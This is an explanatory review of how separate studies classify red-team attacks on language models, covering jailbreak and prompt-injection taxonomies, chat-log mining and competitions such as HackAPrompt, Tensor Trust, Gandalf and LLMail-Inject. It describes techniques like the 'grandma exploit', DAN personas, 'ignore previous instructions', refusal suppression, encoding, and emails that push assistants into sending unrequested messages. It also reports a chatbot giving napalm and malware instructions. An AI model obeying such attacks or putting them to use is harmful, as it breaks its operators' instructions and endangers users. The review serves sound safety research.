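# Do separate studies of red-team attacks arrive at the same strategy and harm categories?

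## What is a taxonomy of red-team attacks, and what does it mean for two of them to agree?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term comes from war games, where a red team plays the enemy to expose its own side's weaknesses. The term spread to computer security and, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, to attacks on large language models, which are programs that produce text in answer to a written prompt. These attacks often need no programming, because an attacker can simply reword a refused request and try again.

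People posted their results on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and research groups began to collect the attacks and sort them into taxonomies, which are lists of named categories, usually with narrow categories nested inside broad ones. A developer can use a taxonomy to see which kinds of attack a test has covered and which it has left out. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes while building their own, and found 1,488 categories in total. Some of those categories must be the same under different names, and some come from groups that sorted attacks by different principles. Telling the two cases apart requires a few definitions.

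### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Companies build applications on language models by giving the model standing instructions, called the system prompt (such as "translate whatever the user types"), and a successful injection makes the model follow the attacker's text instead. In a direct injection the attacker types the text, while in an indirect one a third party plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the ordinary user.

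The terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap, and not everyone separates them in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by how it works. Getting a translation tool to write computer code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. A forbidden request sent to a model with no system prompt can only be a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. NIST defines a jailbreak more loosely, as an attempt by the user to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, and counts system prompts among the means of restriction. Under that definition, the translation example could also be a jailbreak. Two groups can therefore disagree about which attacks to include before either has sorted them into categories.

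### How an attack works and what it aims at

A strategy is the general approach an attack takes, such as role play or encoding. A technique is a concrete form of a strategy, such as a particular persona or cipher. A harm category is a class of bad outcome or content that the attack aims at, such as fraud, malware or self-harm advice. Strategy and harm vary separately. The same techniques tend to work across many models and kinds of misuse, so NIST sorts techniques without regard to the kind of misuse.

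Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built an experiment on this separation in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They took 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies, had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each, and trained a model to reword the requests using each of 40 persuasion techniques. The result is a grid of techniques against harms. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed red teamers about their methods for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, and one described a similar grid, a spreadsheet that crossed adversarial approaches with attributes such as race, gender and age.

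A list of harms is also a poor substitute for a list of strategies in practice. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guarding the Guardrails* that when an attack is spread over several messages, the harmful aim may become explicit only near the end. A filter that looks for harmful content has little to detect in the earlier steps, which make the attack succeed.

A taxonomy divides its items by some property, called an axis, such as strategy or harm. Other axes are how the text reaches the model, how much the attacker knows about the model's internals, and whether a person or a search program found the wording. Damianakis and Psounis criticize earlier taxonomies for using incompatible axes. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, uses only one, which they call construction: how the attacker builds the text, regardless of what it asks for or how it reaches the model. Lists on different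 axes, like a library's subject catalogue and a list of its books by date, don't contradict each other, but they can't confirm each other either.

### From raw material to a list of categories

Inie and colleagues describe step by step how they built their taxonomy. They used grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers start without a hypothesis and build categories and a theory by repeatedly coding and comparing data. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, beginning with the most active posters in online discussions and asking each person to suggest others.

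The analysts began with open coding, in which they attached a short tag to each passage of interest in the recordings without fixing the categories in advance. Two of the authors tagged three interviews together. A third analyst, who was also one of the interviewees, then joined them, and the three split ten more interviews between them. They tagged another two together to align their use of the tags and write down what the tags meant, and the first author tagged the remaining 13. This produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages, a collection the authors call messy.

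The team then grouped the tags into 16 categories and a leftover group, a step called axial coding in grounded theory. Next they decided which categories the final theory would use and what each would contain. For the attack methods, they reread the 190 passages tagged "strategy" and the 134 tagged "tool", listed names, sorted these into specific techniques and broader strategies, and checked the descriptions against what people had said. They ended with 35 techniques under 12 strategies.

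The technique names are mostly the interviewees' own words, while the analysts came up with the names of the strategies and of the broad categories above them. The upper levels of the taxonomy therefore depend more on the analysts' judgement than the lower ones do. For example, the published list of tags shows that "distraction" and "human persuasion" began as separate strategy tags, but in the finished taxonomy Distraction is a technique within a strategy called Persuasion & manipulation. Another team could have kept them separate and still read the interviews correctly.

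To label new data, analysts need a codebook, which lists the categories with definitions and preferably includes rules for hard cases. PIAtlas has a detailed codebook with six classes, each with a test that annotators can apply to the text alone, without guessing at the attacker's intentions. Annotators run the tests in a fixed order and give an attack every label whose test it passes. The codebook also has rules for borderline cases. For example, a persona that the text gives to the model counts as scenario framing, while a human attacker's claim to hold some position counts as social engineering.

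Damianakis and Psounis then had a language model label 8,663 attack texts and quote the words that justified each label. As a check, the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques, where 1 is a perfect match. The codebook is evidently clear enough for a model to apply it much as its author does. It is less certain that an outsider would apply it the same way, since the first author also wrote the codebook.

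Not every list is built up from data in this way. Zeng and colleagues took their persuasion techniques from decades of social science research. Giarrusso and colleagues merged earlier taxonomies, then adjusted the result to fit 1,364 conversations in which students had attacked an Italian model. PIAtlas started from a theory of how a model handles an instruction.

### One request, several categories

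By April 2023, a trick called the "grandma exploit" was circulating online. The user asks the model to play their deceased grandmother, who used to tell them bedtime stories about her work. A faithful story about that work would include information the model normally refuses to give.

The grandma exploit fits most obviously under role play, but it also fits under fiction. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* described it as asking the AI to assume a role. *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025), a French preprint, sorts jailbreaks into four families and uses a grandmother and grandchild to illustrate the role-play family. Gizmodo reported a variant in which users asked for a film script about a grandmother getting her grandson to sleep, so the model wrote a story without playing a character.

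Zeng and colleagues classify the request as persuasion, specifically an emotional appeal. They argue that research on role play and imagined scenes had overlooked the persuasion involved because it treated models as followers of instructions and ignored their susceptibility to ordinary human influence. Inie and colleagues put the request under Distraction, next to asking for a translation, reasoning that an unrelated context gets it past the filter. They chose this category even though their taxonomy has a Roleplaying strategy that includes a technique called Personas.

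I don't think any of these is a mistake.

None of these classifications is wrong. The request combines a persona, a story, a grieving user and a misleading context, so an analyst who can give it only one label has to decide which matters most. A codebook that allows several labels avoids that choice. Under the PIAtlas rules, the persona would count as scenario framing, and a line about how much the user misses her would add social engineering. But the request might not qualify at all, because PIAtlas covers only text that overrides an application's or user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis give this exploit, sent to a model with no system prompt, as an example of what falls outside that scope. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats it as prompt injection. Clyde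 ran inside Discord's chat application and may have had operator instructions to override, in which case both terms could apply.

An attack's harm is separate from its strategy. According to the OECD entry, users of Clyde obtained instructions for napalm, methamphetamine and malware, so one strategy led to at least three harms. Inie and colleagues sort the harms their interviewees mentioned by whether the user intends the outcome and whether it affects the user or other people. They class drug recipes as intended outcomes for the user and automated hacking as an intended outcome for others, so the same grandmother prompt would fall into different categories depending on which it requested.

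### Three grades of agreement

Taxonomies that different people made separately can converge, or agree, at three levels: they can use the same names, give the same definitions, or sort the same items the same way.

Category names are the easiest part of two taxonomies to compare, but the least reliable. Perez and Ribeiro, in early work on prompt injection, used "goal hijacking" for making a model print a target phrase, while Inie and colleagues use it for redirecting a story the model is already telling. "Role play" in NIST's list means that the model adopts a persona. The Roleplaying strategy of Inie and colleagues also includes attackers who claim authority for themselves, which PIAtlas counts as social engineering. Studies can also use different names for the same technique. The interview study uses "Escalating" for starting with a small request and building up, which Zeng and colleagues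 call "foot-in-the-door".

Two taxonomies agree in definitions when they describe a category in the same way, whatever they call it. Researchers record such matches in a crosswalk, a table or set of notes that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, match their family of impersonation and fictional scenarios with "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization" in three earlier taxonomies. The matches in a crosswalk depend on how someone reads the definitions, and some are partial. The same team notes that its entry for fictional framing only partly overlaps with an older category of joking pretexts.

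Agreement in sorting is the most demanding grade. Two groups each apply their own codebook to the same attacks and end up grouping them the same way, whatever they call the categories. The grandmother request shows that two taxonomies can pass the easier tests and fail this one. Zeng and colleagues and Inie and colleagues both recognise role play as a kind of attack and describe it in similar terms, but neither team puts the request there. Both classify it broadly as persuasion, but at the next level down one calls it emotional appeal and the other distraction. How much two taxonomies agree therefore depends on granularity, or how finely they divide their subject. A single request proves little, so a proper comparison needs many attacks and a measure that accounts for matches by chance.

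Measuring agreement also requires applying both taxonomies to the same attacks, and most taxonomies come from different material. Inie and colleagues call their categories comparable to the ten jailbreak patterns that Liu and colleagues drew from 78 prompts on one website. That is a judgement about names and definitions, so it doesn't show whether the two teams would sort a given attack the same way.

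### Why the studies have to be separate

A single taxonomy may reflect its creators' training, data or taste. If a second team, using different data and unaware of the first list, arrives at the same categories, the first team's habits can't explain the match, and the attacks are more likely to fall into those groups.

Agreement between two teams is much stronger evidence that their categories are real if the teams worked separately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first team's categories are equally likely to reflect real divisions among attacks or just that team's taste. Suppose also that a separate second team would reproduce them with probability 0.8 if the divisions are real and 0.1 if they are not. Agreement then raises the odds that the divisions are real from 1:1 to 8:1. If the second team instead starts from the first team's list, it will probably reproduce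 the categories either way, with probabilities of perhaps 0.9 and 0.8. Agreement then raises the odds only to about 1.1:1, even though the published categories look just as similar.

A taxonomy is derived independently of another if it doesn't draw on that taxonomy, its data or its sources. Giarrusso and colleagues openly set out to merge earlier taxonomies, so the resemblance between their list and those taxonomies doesn't confirm either. Shared sources are harder to spot, because two research groups that have never met may be studying the same few people. The red teamers in the interview study regarded attacking models as a team effort, and one estimated that at most a dozen people were active on Twitter, all adopting and reworking each other's ideas.

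The grandmother request spread this way. Zeng and colleagues trace it to a Reddit user, and the French preprint takes its version from an earlier publication. Inie and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023, about three months before the date of the OECD entry, and they don't credit the request to any interviewee. They seem to have added it later from the web. Several taxonomies have a category that covers it, probably because of one viral post.

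Damianakis and Psounis include a version of the requirement in their codebook, adding a new class only after it recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. Even fully separate studies would share one influence, though, because "role play" and "persuasion" are ordinary words that any team of analysts knows before it reads its first attack.

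## What categories came out of collected jailbreaks, chat logs and interviews?

Most early lists began with jailbreaks that people had posted online. These were free to collect, and someone had usually found that they worked. Other researchers interviewed attackers, watched volunteers write jailbreaks, or searched logs of everyday chatbot conversations. Some attacks appear in one of these sources but can't appear in another, so it matters where a category came from.

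### Posted prompts

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took their prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website whose makers claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet. They went through the prompts on the site from 11 February to 27 April 2023 and kept the 78 that people had written specifically to get past ChatGPT's safety measures. They treated a jailbreak as a template with a gap for a forbidden question, so strategy and harm were separate before any sorting began. For the harms, they took eight disallowed uses from OpenAI's policy and wrote five questions for each.

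Three of the authors sorted the prompts independently, met to compare results, revised the categories and sorted the prompts again until they agreed. They call this open coding, which usually starts without preset categories, but they began with eight patterns from a guide on the Learn Prompting website, then merged some and added new ones. A pattern on the final list may therefore come from that guide as much as from the 78 prompts. They also don't report how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

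They ended with ten patterns, which they grouped into three types according to the intention behind the prompt.

| Type | Pattern | What the prompt does | Prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character Role Play | Gives the model a persona | 70 |
| | Assumed Responsibility | Gets the model to "assume responsibility" | 62 |
| | Research Experiment | Imitates a scientific experiment | 2 |
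| Attention shifting | Text Continuation | Asks the model to continue a text | 3 |
| | Logical Reasoning | Sets a reasoning task | 2 |
| | Program Execution | Asks the model to run a program | 2 |
| | Translation | Asks for a translation | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | Superior Model | Invokes a more powerful model | 10 |
| | Sudo Mode | Invokes a mode with administrator's rights | 2 |
| | Simulate Jailbreaking | Acts out the process of jailbreaking | 2 |

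The counts in the last column are calculated from the paper's test results, in which each prompt accounts for 25 attempts per disallowed use. They add up to 156, or two labels per prompt on average, because a prompt could have several patterns.

A pretending prompt still asks the model to answer a question, but sets the exchange inside a game or story. Attention shifting changes both the setting and the purpose. The prompt asks the model to write a paragraph or work out what a piece of code would print, and doing so produces the forbidden answer. Privilege escalation tries to lift the restrictions themselves so that the user can then ask anything.

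Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5. Of the two prompts without pretending, one asked the model to guess the output of an invented Python function, and the other told it to simulate a developer mode. Liu and colleagues say pretending is more common because it is easier. Anyone can invent a scene, but a translation attack requires knowing two languages and a sudo attack requires some knowledge of computing.

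That may be right, but the numbers also depend on what people on one website liked to post. The 78 prompts include at least four versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that gives the model an unrestricted alter ego, each counted separately. The 97 per cent share for pretending therefore partly measures how often users reworked a popular template.

The counts also raise doubts about some of the divisions. Of the 76 pretending prompts, 70 are labelled Character Role Play and 62 Assumed Responsibility, so the two largest categories overlap in at least 56 prompts. The one-line definition of Assumed Responsibility wouldn't help an outsider separate the two categories, although the authors put longer descriptions on a website. Seven of the ten patterns have three prompts or fewer. Simulate Jailbreaking, reported as the most effective pattern, succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts, but those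 attempts used only two prompts.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected a larger and more varied set of 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They dropped prompts with negative votes and removed duplicates, but deliberately kept every version of DAN. Because they wanted to study what people can write by hand, they included only prompts in natural, well-formed language, so attacks in scrambled or encoded text were unlikely to be included.

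Three researchers read the prompts separately, and each drafted a set of categories and patterns. The team then merged and refined these into a codebook. Two coders applied it and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This high score measures only how consistently two people can use a finished codebook. Comparing the three first drafts would be a better test of whether analysts arrive at the same categories on their own.

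The codebook has five categories:

- **Disguised Intent** presents the request as harmless. The user claims to be testing the model (Research and Testing) or says that it's all for a laugh (Joking Pretext).
- **Role Play** has the model take on a character (Defined Persona) or act out a fictional situation (Imagined Scenario).
- **Structured Response** dictates the form of the answer, which has to be in another language (Language Translation), continue from a given opening (Text Continuation) or take the form of code (Program Execution).
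- **Virtual AI Simulation** asks the model to imitate an AI: itself with more privileges (Superior Mode), itself with its behaviour reversed (Opposite Mode) or a different, fictional system (Alternate Model).
- **Hybrid Strategies** covers prompts that combine several of these and has no patterns of its own.

A collection nearly six times the size of the earlier one also produced ten patterns. Teams seem to find about ten categories convenient, whatever the size of the collection. When a prompt combined several patterns, Liu and colleagues gave it every label that fit, while Yu and colleagues put it in a separate category for mixed prompts.

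### The same prompts, sentence by sentence

In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reused the corpus of Liu and colleagues but categorized it differently. They were building software to show security staff which parts of a jailbreak make it succeed, so they needed categories for parts of prompts. They split the prompts into sentences, compared similar sentences across prompts and settled on definitions in brainstorming sessions with security experts. Two authors and one of the experts, a doctoral student, then coded the corpus separately and resolved their differences by discussion.

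They found eight components. Scene Introduction gives the background, Subject Characteristic describes the personality of the character the model is to play, and Task Operation lists actions to perform or rules to follow. Output Specification sets the content and format of the answer, and Output Constraint rules things out of it, such as apologies. The other components are Dialogue Example, Requirement Reminder (a repetition of an earlier rule) and Question Placeholder, where the forbidden question goes. They separate Output Constraint from Output Specification because a ban on apologies uses the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, while a format request does not.

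They kept the old pattern labels next to the new ones, so we can see what each of the ten patterns consists of. In Character Role Play prompts, 39 per cent of sentences are about a character's personality, compared with 50 per cent in Assumed Responsibility and 38 per cent in Superior Model. Most of these sentences describe somebody free of ethical limits. Superior Model is a privilege escalation pattern, but its prompts are structured much like the pretending ones. In Simulate Jailbreaking, another privilege escalation pattern, the share is even higher, at 34 of 51 sentences.

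In Program Execution, by contrast, 15 of 33 sentences give the model tasks and only 6 describe a character. Text Continuation and Logical Reasoning also have more task sentences than character descriptions, but they contain only 14 and 18 sentences.

On this evidence, attention shifting is a distinct way of building a prompt, while privilege escalation is mostly pretending with a more powerful character. I'm a little less confident in this than the percentages would justify, because when a prompt has several labels, its sentences probably count toward several patterns, which would make those patterns look more alike.

 

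### Attackers' own accounts

A posted prompt doesn't show the failed attempts before it or what its writer did besides typing. Inie and colleagues covered some of this in 1,603 minutes of recorded interviews, held in the winter of 2022–23. After the first interview, the researchers realised how much concrete examples helped, so they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model while talking through what they were doing. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, a penetration tester, an artist, students and a weed farm inventory worker. The group was overwhelmingly male. Only four of twelve practitioners who were not men agreed to an interview.

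The finished taxonomy sorts 12 strategies and 35 techniques into five groups. The analysts named the strategies, and most of the techniques keep the names the interviewees used.

| Group | Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code & encode | iPython, Base64, ROT13, SQL, matrices, transformer translatable tokens, stop sequences |
| | Prompt injection | Ignore previous instructions, strong arm attack, stop sequences |
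| | Stylizing | Formal language, servile language, synonymous language, capitalizing, give examples |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion & manipulation | Distraction, escalating, reverse psychology |
| | Socratic questioning | Identity characteristics, social hierarchies |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Unreal computing |
| | World building | Opposite world, scenarios |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Poetry, games, forum posts |
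| | Re-storying | Goal hijacking |
| | Roleplaying | Claim authority, DAN, personas |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Regenerate response, clean slate, changing temperature |
| | Meta-prompting | Perspective-shifting, ask for examples |

Language strategies change the language of the prompt, for example to program code or to Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Prompt injection, which other researchers treat as a whole class of attack, is one of the three strategies in this group. Rhetoric strategies are those that would also work on a person. One of them, Socratic questioning, uses innocent-sounding questions that hint at a social group to bring out the model's biases. It is the only strategy on the list that targets a particular harm.

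Possible worlds and fictionalizing can be hard to tell apart. In a possible world, the attacker describes a setting with different ethics or even different physics, such as a gladiator fight where killing is expected or an imaginary computer on which every website exists. Fictionalizing borrows a character or a genre, such as a poem or a forum post, that appears in the model's training data. A story about a character with no morals could go in either group.

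The Scattershot techniques would not appear in a collection of prompts, because the attacker may leave the wording unchanged and regenerate the answer, start a new conversation, or raise the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. In meta-prompting, the attacker asks the model itself to help with the attack, which a reader of the final prompt might not notice.

Some of the techniques are hardly attacks. "Claim authority" comes from an interviewee who said that a model gives more accurate answers to somebody who writes like a professor, and "give examples" is standard advice for getting any useful output. Inie and colleagues say they left out most non-adversarial uses, but that the boundary is often unclear. The total of 35 is also slightly too high, because stop sequences (markers that make the model treat the user's input as finished) appear under two strategies.

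Yu and colleagues also studied how 92 people from varied backgrounds, many without special knowledge of language models, wrote jailbreaks. The researchers found eight approaches, which they grouped under three themes: asking directly, imitating existing jailbreaks and designing a prompt with an AI's help. In three of the approaches, a model helps with the attack as a co-designer, a proxy or a prompt engineering tool. Two others are Minimal Modification and Initial Direct Input.

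The remaining three, Role Play, Disguised Intent and Virtual AI Simulation, come from the team's codebook for posted prompts, so their reappearance among the volunteers is weak evidence that novices come up with the same strategies unaided. The approaches that use a model's help are more informative, because the team had no reason to include them based on the 448 prompts. The interview study has a similar strategy, meta-prompting.

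Inexperienced participants often succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher did better.

### Chat logs

People choose which jailbreaks to post with an audience in mind, and study participants know that researchers are watching. Logs of ordinary conversations avoid both problems. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by a team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI, Seoul National University and Carnegie Mellon, searched two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for jailbreaks by users nobody had asked to attack a model.

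The team took single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the user's message or the reply. To weed out plain requests, they sent each message to a model with light safety training and kept those whose answers a safety classifier judged harmful. This left 16,854 prompts. Because the search covered only single exchanges, the list excludes attacks that build up over several messages, such as the interviewees' escalation.

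The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and wrote down 35 tactics with definitions. The list is flat, with no broader categories, but most of the entries belong to a few families:

- **Roles and powers**: assigning the model a personality, having it play an evil bot or a sexual character, contrasting a good bot with a bad one, granting it forbidden capabilities.
- **Orders**: enforcing compliance or rule-breaking, telling it to ignore earlier instructions, suppressing apologies, supplying the first words of the answer, having it carry on past a refusal, demanding a template or a step-by-step answer.
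- **Justifications**: inventing a moral dilemma, giving the request a noble purpose, describing it in positive or softened words, presenting it as pretence, asking politely.
- **Concealment**: coded language, implied harm, folding the request into another task, or putting it into a conversation, a play script or a data format such as JSON or CSV.
- **Padding**: irrelevant details, irrelevant instructions, and arbitrary constraints on wording or style.

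The remaining entries include giving detailed context, providing harmful examples for the model to copy, turning the exchange into a game, and asking for something rare.

GPT-4 mined the rest of the prompts. For each one, it first wrote a bare version of the request. It then compared the two versions and listed every tactic in the original, quoting the words that showed it. Each tactic was either one of the 35 or a new one that GPT-4 defined. This produced 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt. Since GPT-4 often gave one idea several names, the team used a program that turns sentences into numerical vectors to group tactics with similar definitions, which left 5,688 clusters. The most common themes were role play, coded language, fictional characters, surrogate modality (a play script or data file in place of a plain request), detailed characters, denial of ethical constraints, rule breaking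 and third parties. The 20 largest clusters together account for only a small fraction of the total.

The team's comparison method probably inflated the number of tactics. GPT-4 produced each simple harmful request by stripping down what a user wrote, but for the comparison the team told it that the user had revised the simple request into a more complicated one to get past the safeguards. GPT-4 could then count any detail it had removed as a tactic, whether or not the user meant it as one. One example of an "irrelevant distractor instruction" is a request for an extremely long story with plenty of dialogue, but the user more likely wanted a long story than meant to hide something.

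Using the logs also mixed harm categories into a list of strategies. Many of the flagged conversations were sexual, so "roleplay as a sexual character" is listed separately from "roleplay as an evil bot", although the two differ mainly in the content the user wants.

The 5,688 clusters include repeats, and some group together tactics that ought to be separate. One cluster, about obscuring explicit language with euphemisms, is nearly the same as the hand-written tactic of coded language. Another, about playing a rule-breaking entity, contains a definition about threatening the model's existence, which is a different idea.

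### How complete the lists are

Liu and colleagues make the boldest claim, that their model "encompasses all existing prompts", but this can only be true of their own 78 prompts. They later concede that there are probably many ways to jailbreak a language model that they don't know about. They recommend building a taxonomy from the top down instead, for example by treating jailbreaks as malware and borrowing security researchers' existing malware categories.

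Yu and colleagues based their list on 448 prompts, but their 92 volunteers still produced patterns and approaches that the team had not seen before.

Inie and colleagues stopped at 28 interviews because their categories had reached saturation, meaning that new interviews added little. This is a standard stopping rule in grounded theory, but it only applies to the kind of people interviewed, and many of these interviewees had recommended one another. One analyst also tagged the last 13 interviews alone, after most of the tags had been created, which makes it easier to fit a new remark into an old category. The team claims only to have covered everything in its interviews. They expect many of the techniques to be out of date by publication, and note that techniques tend to become outdated faster than the broader strategies they belong to. By the end of the paper, they write more confidently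 that later taxonomies "only confirm and support" their findings, based on a few matching categories.

WildTeaming does not claim its list of tactics is complete, but it stresses how much it added. It says nobody had systematically documented some of its tactics, including cloaking harm in humour, though Yu and colleagues had Joking Pretext in their codebook the same year. WildTeaming also argues that its logs are richer than earlier collections, but this is partly because it analysed more prompts. The same procedure found 510 clusters in a collection of 666 jailbreak templates and 11 times as many in the logs, using 25 times as many prompts. The templates had slightly more tactics per prompt.

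The overlap between the two logs is a better sign of how many tactics remain undiscovered. Clustered separately, LMSYS-Chat-1M yields 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903. Together they yield 5,688, so only about 740 seem to occur in both, fewer than a third of the smaller set. If few tactics remained to be found, the second log should have added far fewer. But the program counts every near-duplicate it fails to merge as a new tactic, and a looser similarity threshold would have left fewer clusters and a larger overlap.

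## What categories came out of prompt-hacking competitions?

In a prompt-hacking competition, the organisers give many people the same goal, usually against the same few models, and record every attempt. The records include the failed attempts that people rarely post online, and a program can check which attempts worked. The drawback is that the organisers choose the goal and the defences, and the attackers adapt to both.

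### How a competition produces data

The goal in a prompt-hacking competition has to be something a program can recognise. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that drew more than 2,800 people. The organisers wrote ten prompt templates modelled on real applications, such as an instruction to translate a sentence into Spanish, and left a gap in each for the competitor's text. Competitors had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key, whatever the template was for. The organisers chose a harmless phrase partly so that competitors wouldn't need to generate dangerous content.

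The challenges became harder. Some filters rejected words such as "PWNED", and the ninth challenge put a backslash before every character of the input. Competitors solved nine of the ten within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

A successful prompt scored *d* × (100,000 − *t*), where *d* is the difficulty of the challenge from 1 to 10 and *t* is the length of the prompt in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT, the hardest of the three models. Competitors sent 276,506 practice prompts to ChatGPT, 227,801 to FlanT5-XXL, which had its own cash prize, and 55,854 to GPT-3, the default, which the organisers had expected to be the most popular target.

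*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players write defences as well as attacks. Each player protects a simulated bank account with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, and an attacker's text goes between the two instructions. If GPT-3.5 Turbo then answers "access granted", the attacker takes part of the account's balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward. The team released 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct, and 46,457 defences.

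Gandalf, a game by the AI security company Lakera, has a simpler goal, which is to extract a password that the model knows. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 attacks from the game with their paper *Gandalf the Red*. They label an attack by whether it extracted the password. They criticise tests that look for malicious intent instead, because a defence can stop obvious attacks that would fail anyway and still miss a subtle one that works.

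In these three contests, the attacker types straight into the prompt. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for indirect injection. Participants wrote an email to a simulated inbox, and a simulated user then asked an AI assistant a fixed question about that inbox. To succeed, the email had to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for, to the right address and with the right content.

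The contest had four levels:

1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
2. The user asks for a summary of the ten latest, with the attacker's in the middle.
3. The user asks about a named project, and a search program picks the ten most relevant emails, so the attack first has to get itself picked.
4. The search works in the same way, but the assistant also has to leak a profit forecast from another email.

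The organisers combined each level with five defences. Spotlighting replaces the spaces in emails with a marker string and tells the model not to obey marked text. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, and the LLM judge, a second language model, both look for injections. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, checking for signs of drift from the user's task. The fifth defence combined the other four. With two target models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, this made 40 sub-levels.

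Participants knew which defences they faced. They could see which steps of their attack had succeeded, but not the assistant's answers. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. For the second, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist that rejected successful first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. Over both phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 unique prompts.

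Most attempts in these contests failed. In HackAPrompt's practice area, 7.7 per cent of 560,161 prompts worked. Of the 41,596 prompts formally submitted, 83.2 per cent worked, because competitors mostly submitted prompts they had already tested. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (less than one per cent) completed every step. Another 21,400 would have done so if a defence hadn't caught them.

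Many attackers can get through even when few attempts succeed, so Pfister and colleagues measure security by the share of attackers who never get through. On the fourth level, 60 per cent of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind the text classifier eventually got through, as did 17 per cent of those that faced all the defences at once. Across levels, teams that beat the LLM judge had failed 506 times on average before their first success, compared with 89 times for the classifier.

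Competitions are good at collecting failed attacks, but researchers have made little use of these attacks in building categories. Toyer and colleagues looked for strategies only among successful attacks, as did Abdelnabi and colleagues when building their most detailed list. Neither list would include a strategy that hundreds of people tried without success.

### HackAPrompt's 29 techniques

Schulhoff and colleagues sorted attacks into 29 techniques, which they call a taxonomical ontology. They built it in five steps:

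1. They reviewed the literature and listed every technique they found.
2. They removed duplicates. For example, "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" had similar definitions, both involving breaking a request into parts for the model to reassemble.
3. They added attacks from the competition that they had not seen described before.
4. They chose the definition that suited each technique best and changed confusing names. Two earlier papers had used "Direct Instruction Attack" and "Direct Injection Attack" for different things, so they adopted "Context Continuation" and "Context Ignoring" instead.
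5. They broke techniques into component parts. A Special Case attack, for instance, consists of a simple instruction and a phrase such as "special instruction" that presents it as an exception.

They call the result an ontology because of the fifth step. An ordinary taxonomy records only that one thing is a kind of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, while theirs also records that one technique can be part of another.

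Several of the techniques belong to four groups:

- **Context Switching** changes what the surrounding text appears to be about. The attacker can carry on the template's own sentence (Context Continuation), bring the original task to an apparent end and start a new one (Context Termination), or insert a line of dashes that looks like a boundary (Separators).
- **Obfuscation** hides words by encoding them, misspelling them or translating them.
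- **Task Deflection** disguises the request as another task, such as filling in a blank, completing a sentence or joining fragments of text.
- **Cognitive Hacking** uses role play to create a setting in which the model is easier to control. One form is Virtualization, which moves the model towards such a setting over several messages.

The remaining techniques include Few Shot, which gives the model a pattern of examples to continue, and Refusal Suppression, which tells the model not to use words it would need to refuse. Others dictate the opening words or style of the answer, repeat an instruction several times, or bury it among distractions.

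More of the list comes from earlier papers than from the contest. The authors credit at least 16 entries to five earlier papers and also drew on the ten patterns of Liu and colleagues, so any resemblance to those lists is weak confirmation. Virtualization can't have come from the contest, because each attempt there was a single input. Two of the less familiar entries, Special Case and Defined Dictionary, came from people the organisers thank by name, one who tested the challenges before launch and another who made his discovery just before the competition.

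To see how common the techniques were, the team gave GPT-4 the definitions and had it classify 1,000 competition prompts. Simple and compound instructions appeared in almost every prompt. A compound instruction is any attack that gives two or more instructions, so the category covers most of what people type and does little to distinguish attacks.

It isn't clear which technique came next. The paper's text gives Context Ignoring, in which the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but the chart's caption gives Context Continuation. The authors introduced these two names to prevent confusion. GPT-4 agreed with the authors' labels only about 75 per cent of the time, so small differences between techniques would mean little anyway.

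### Attacks that fit one contest

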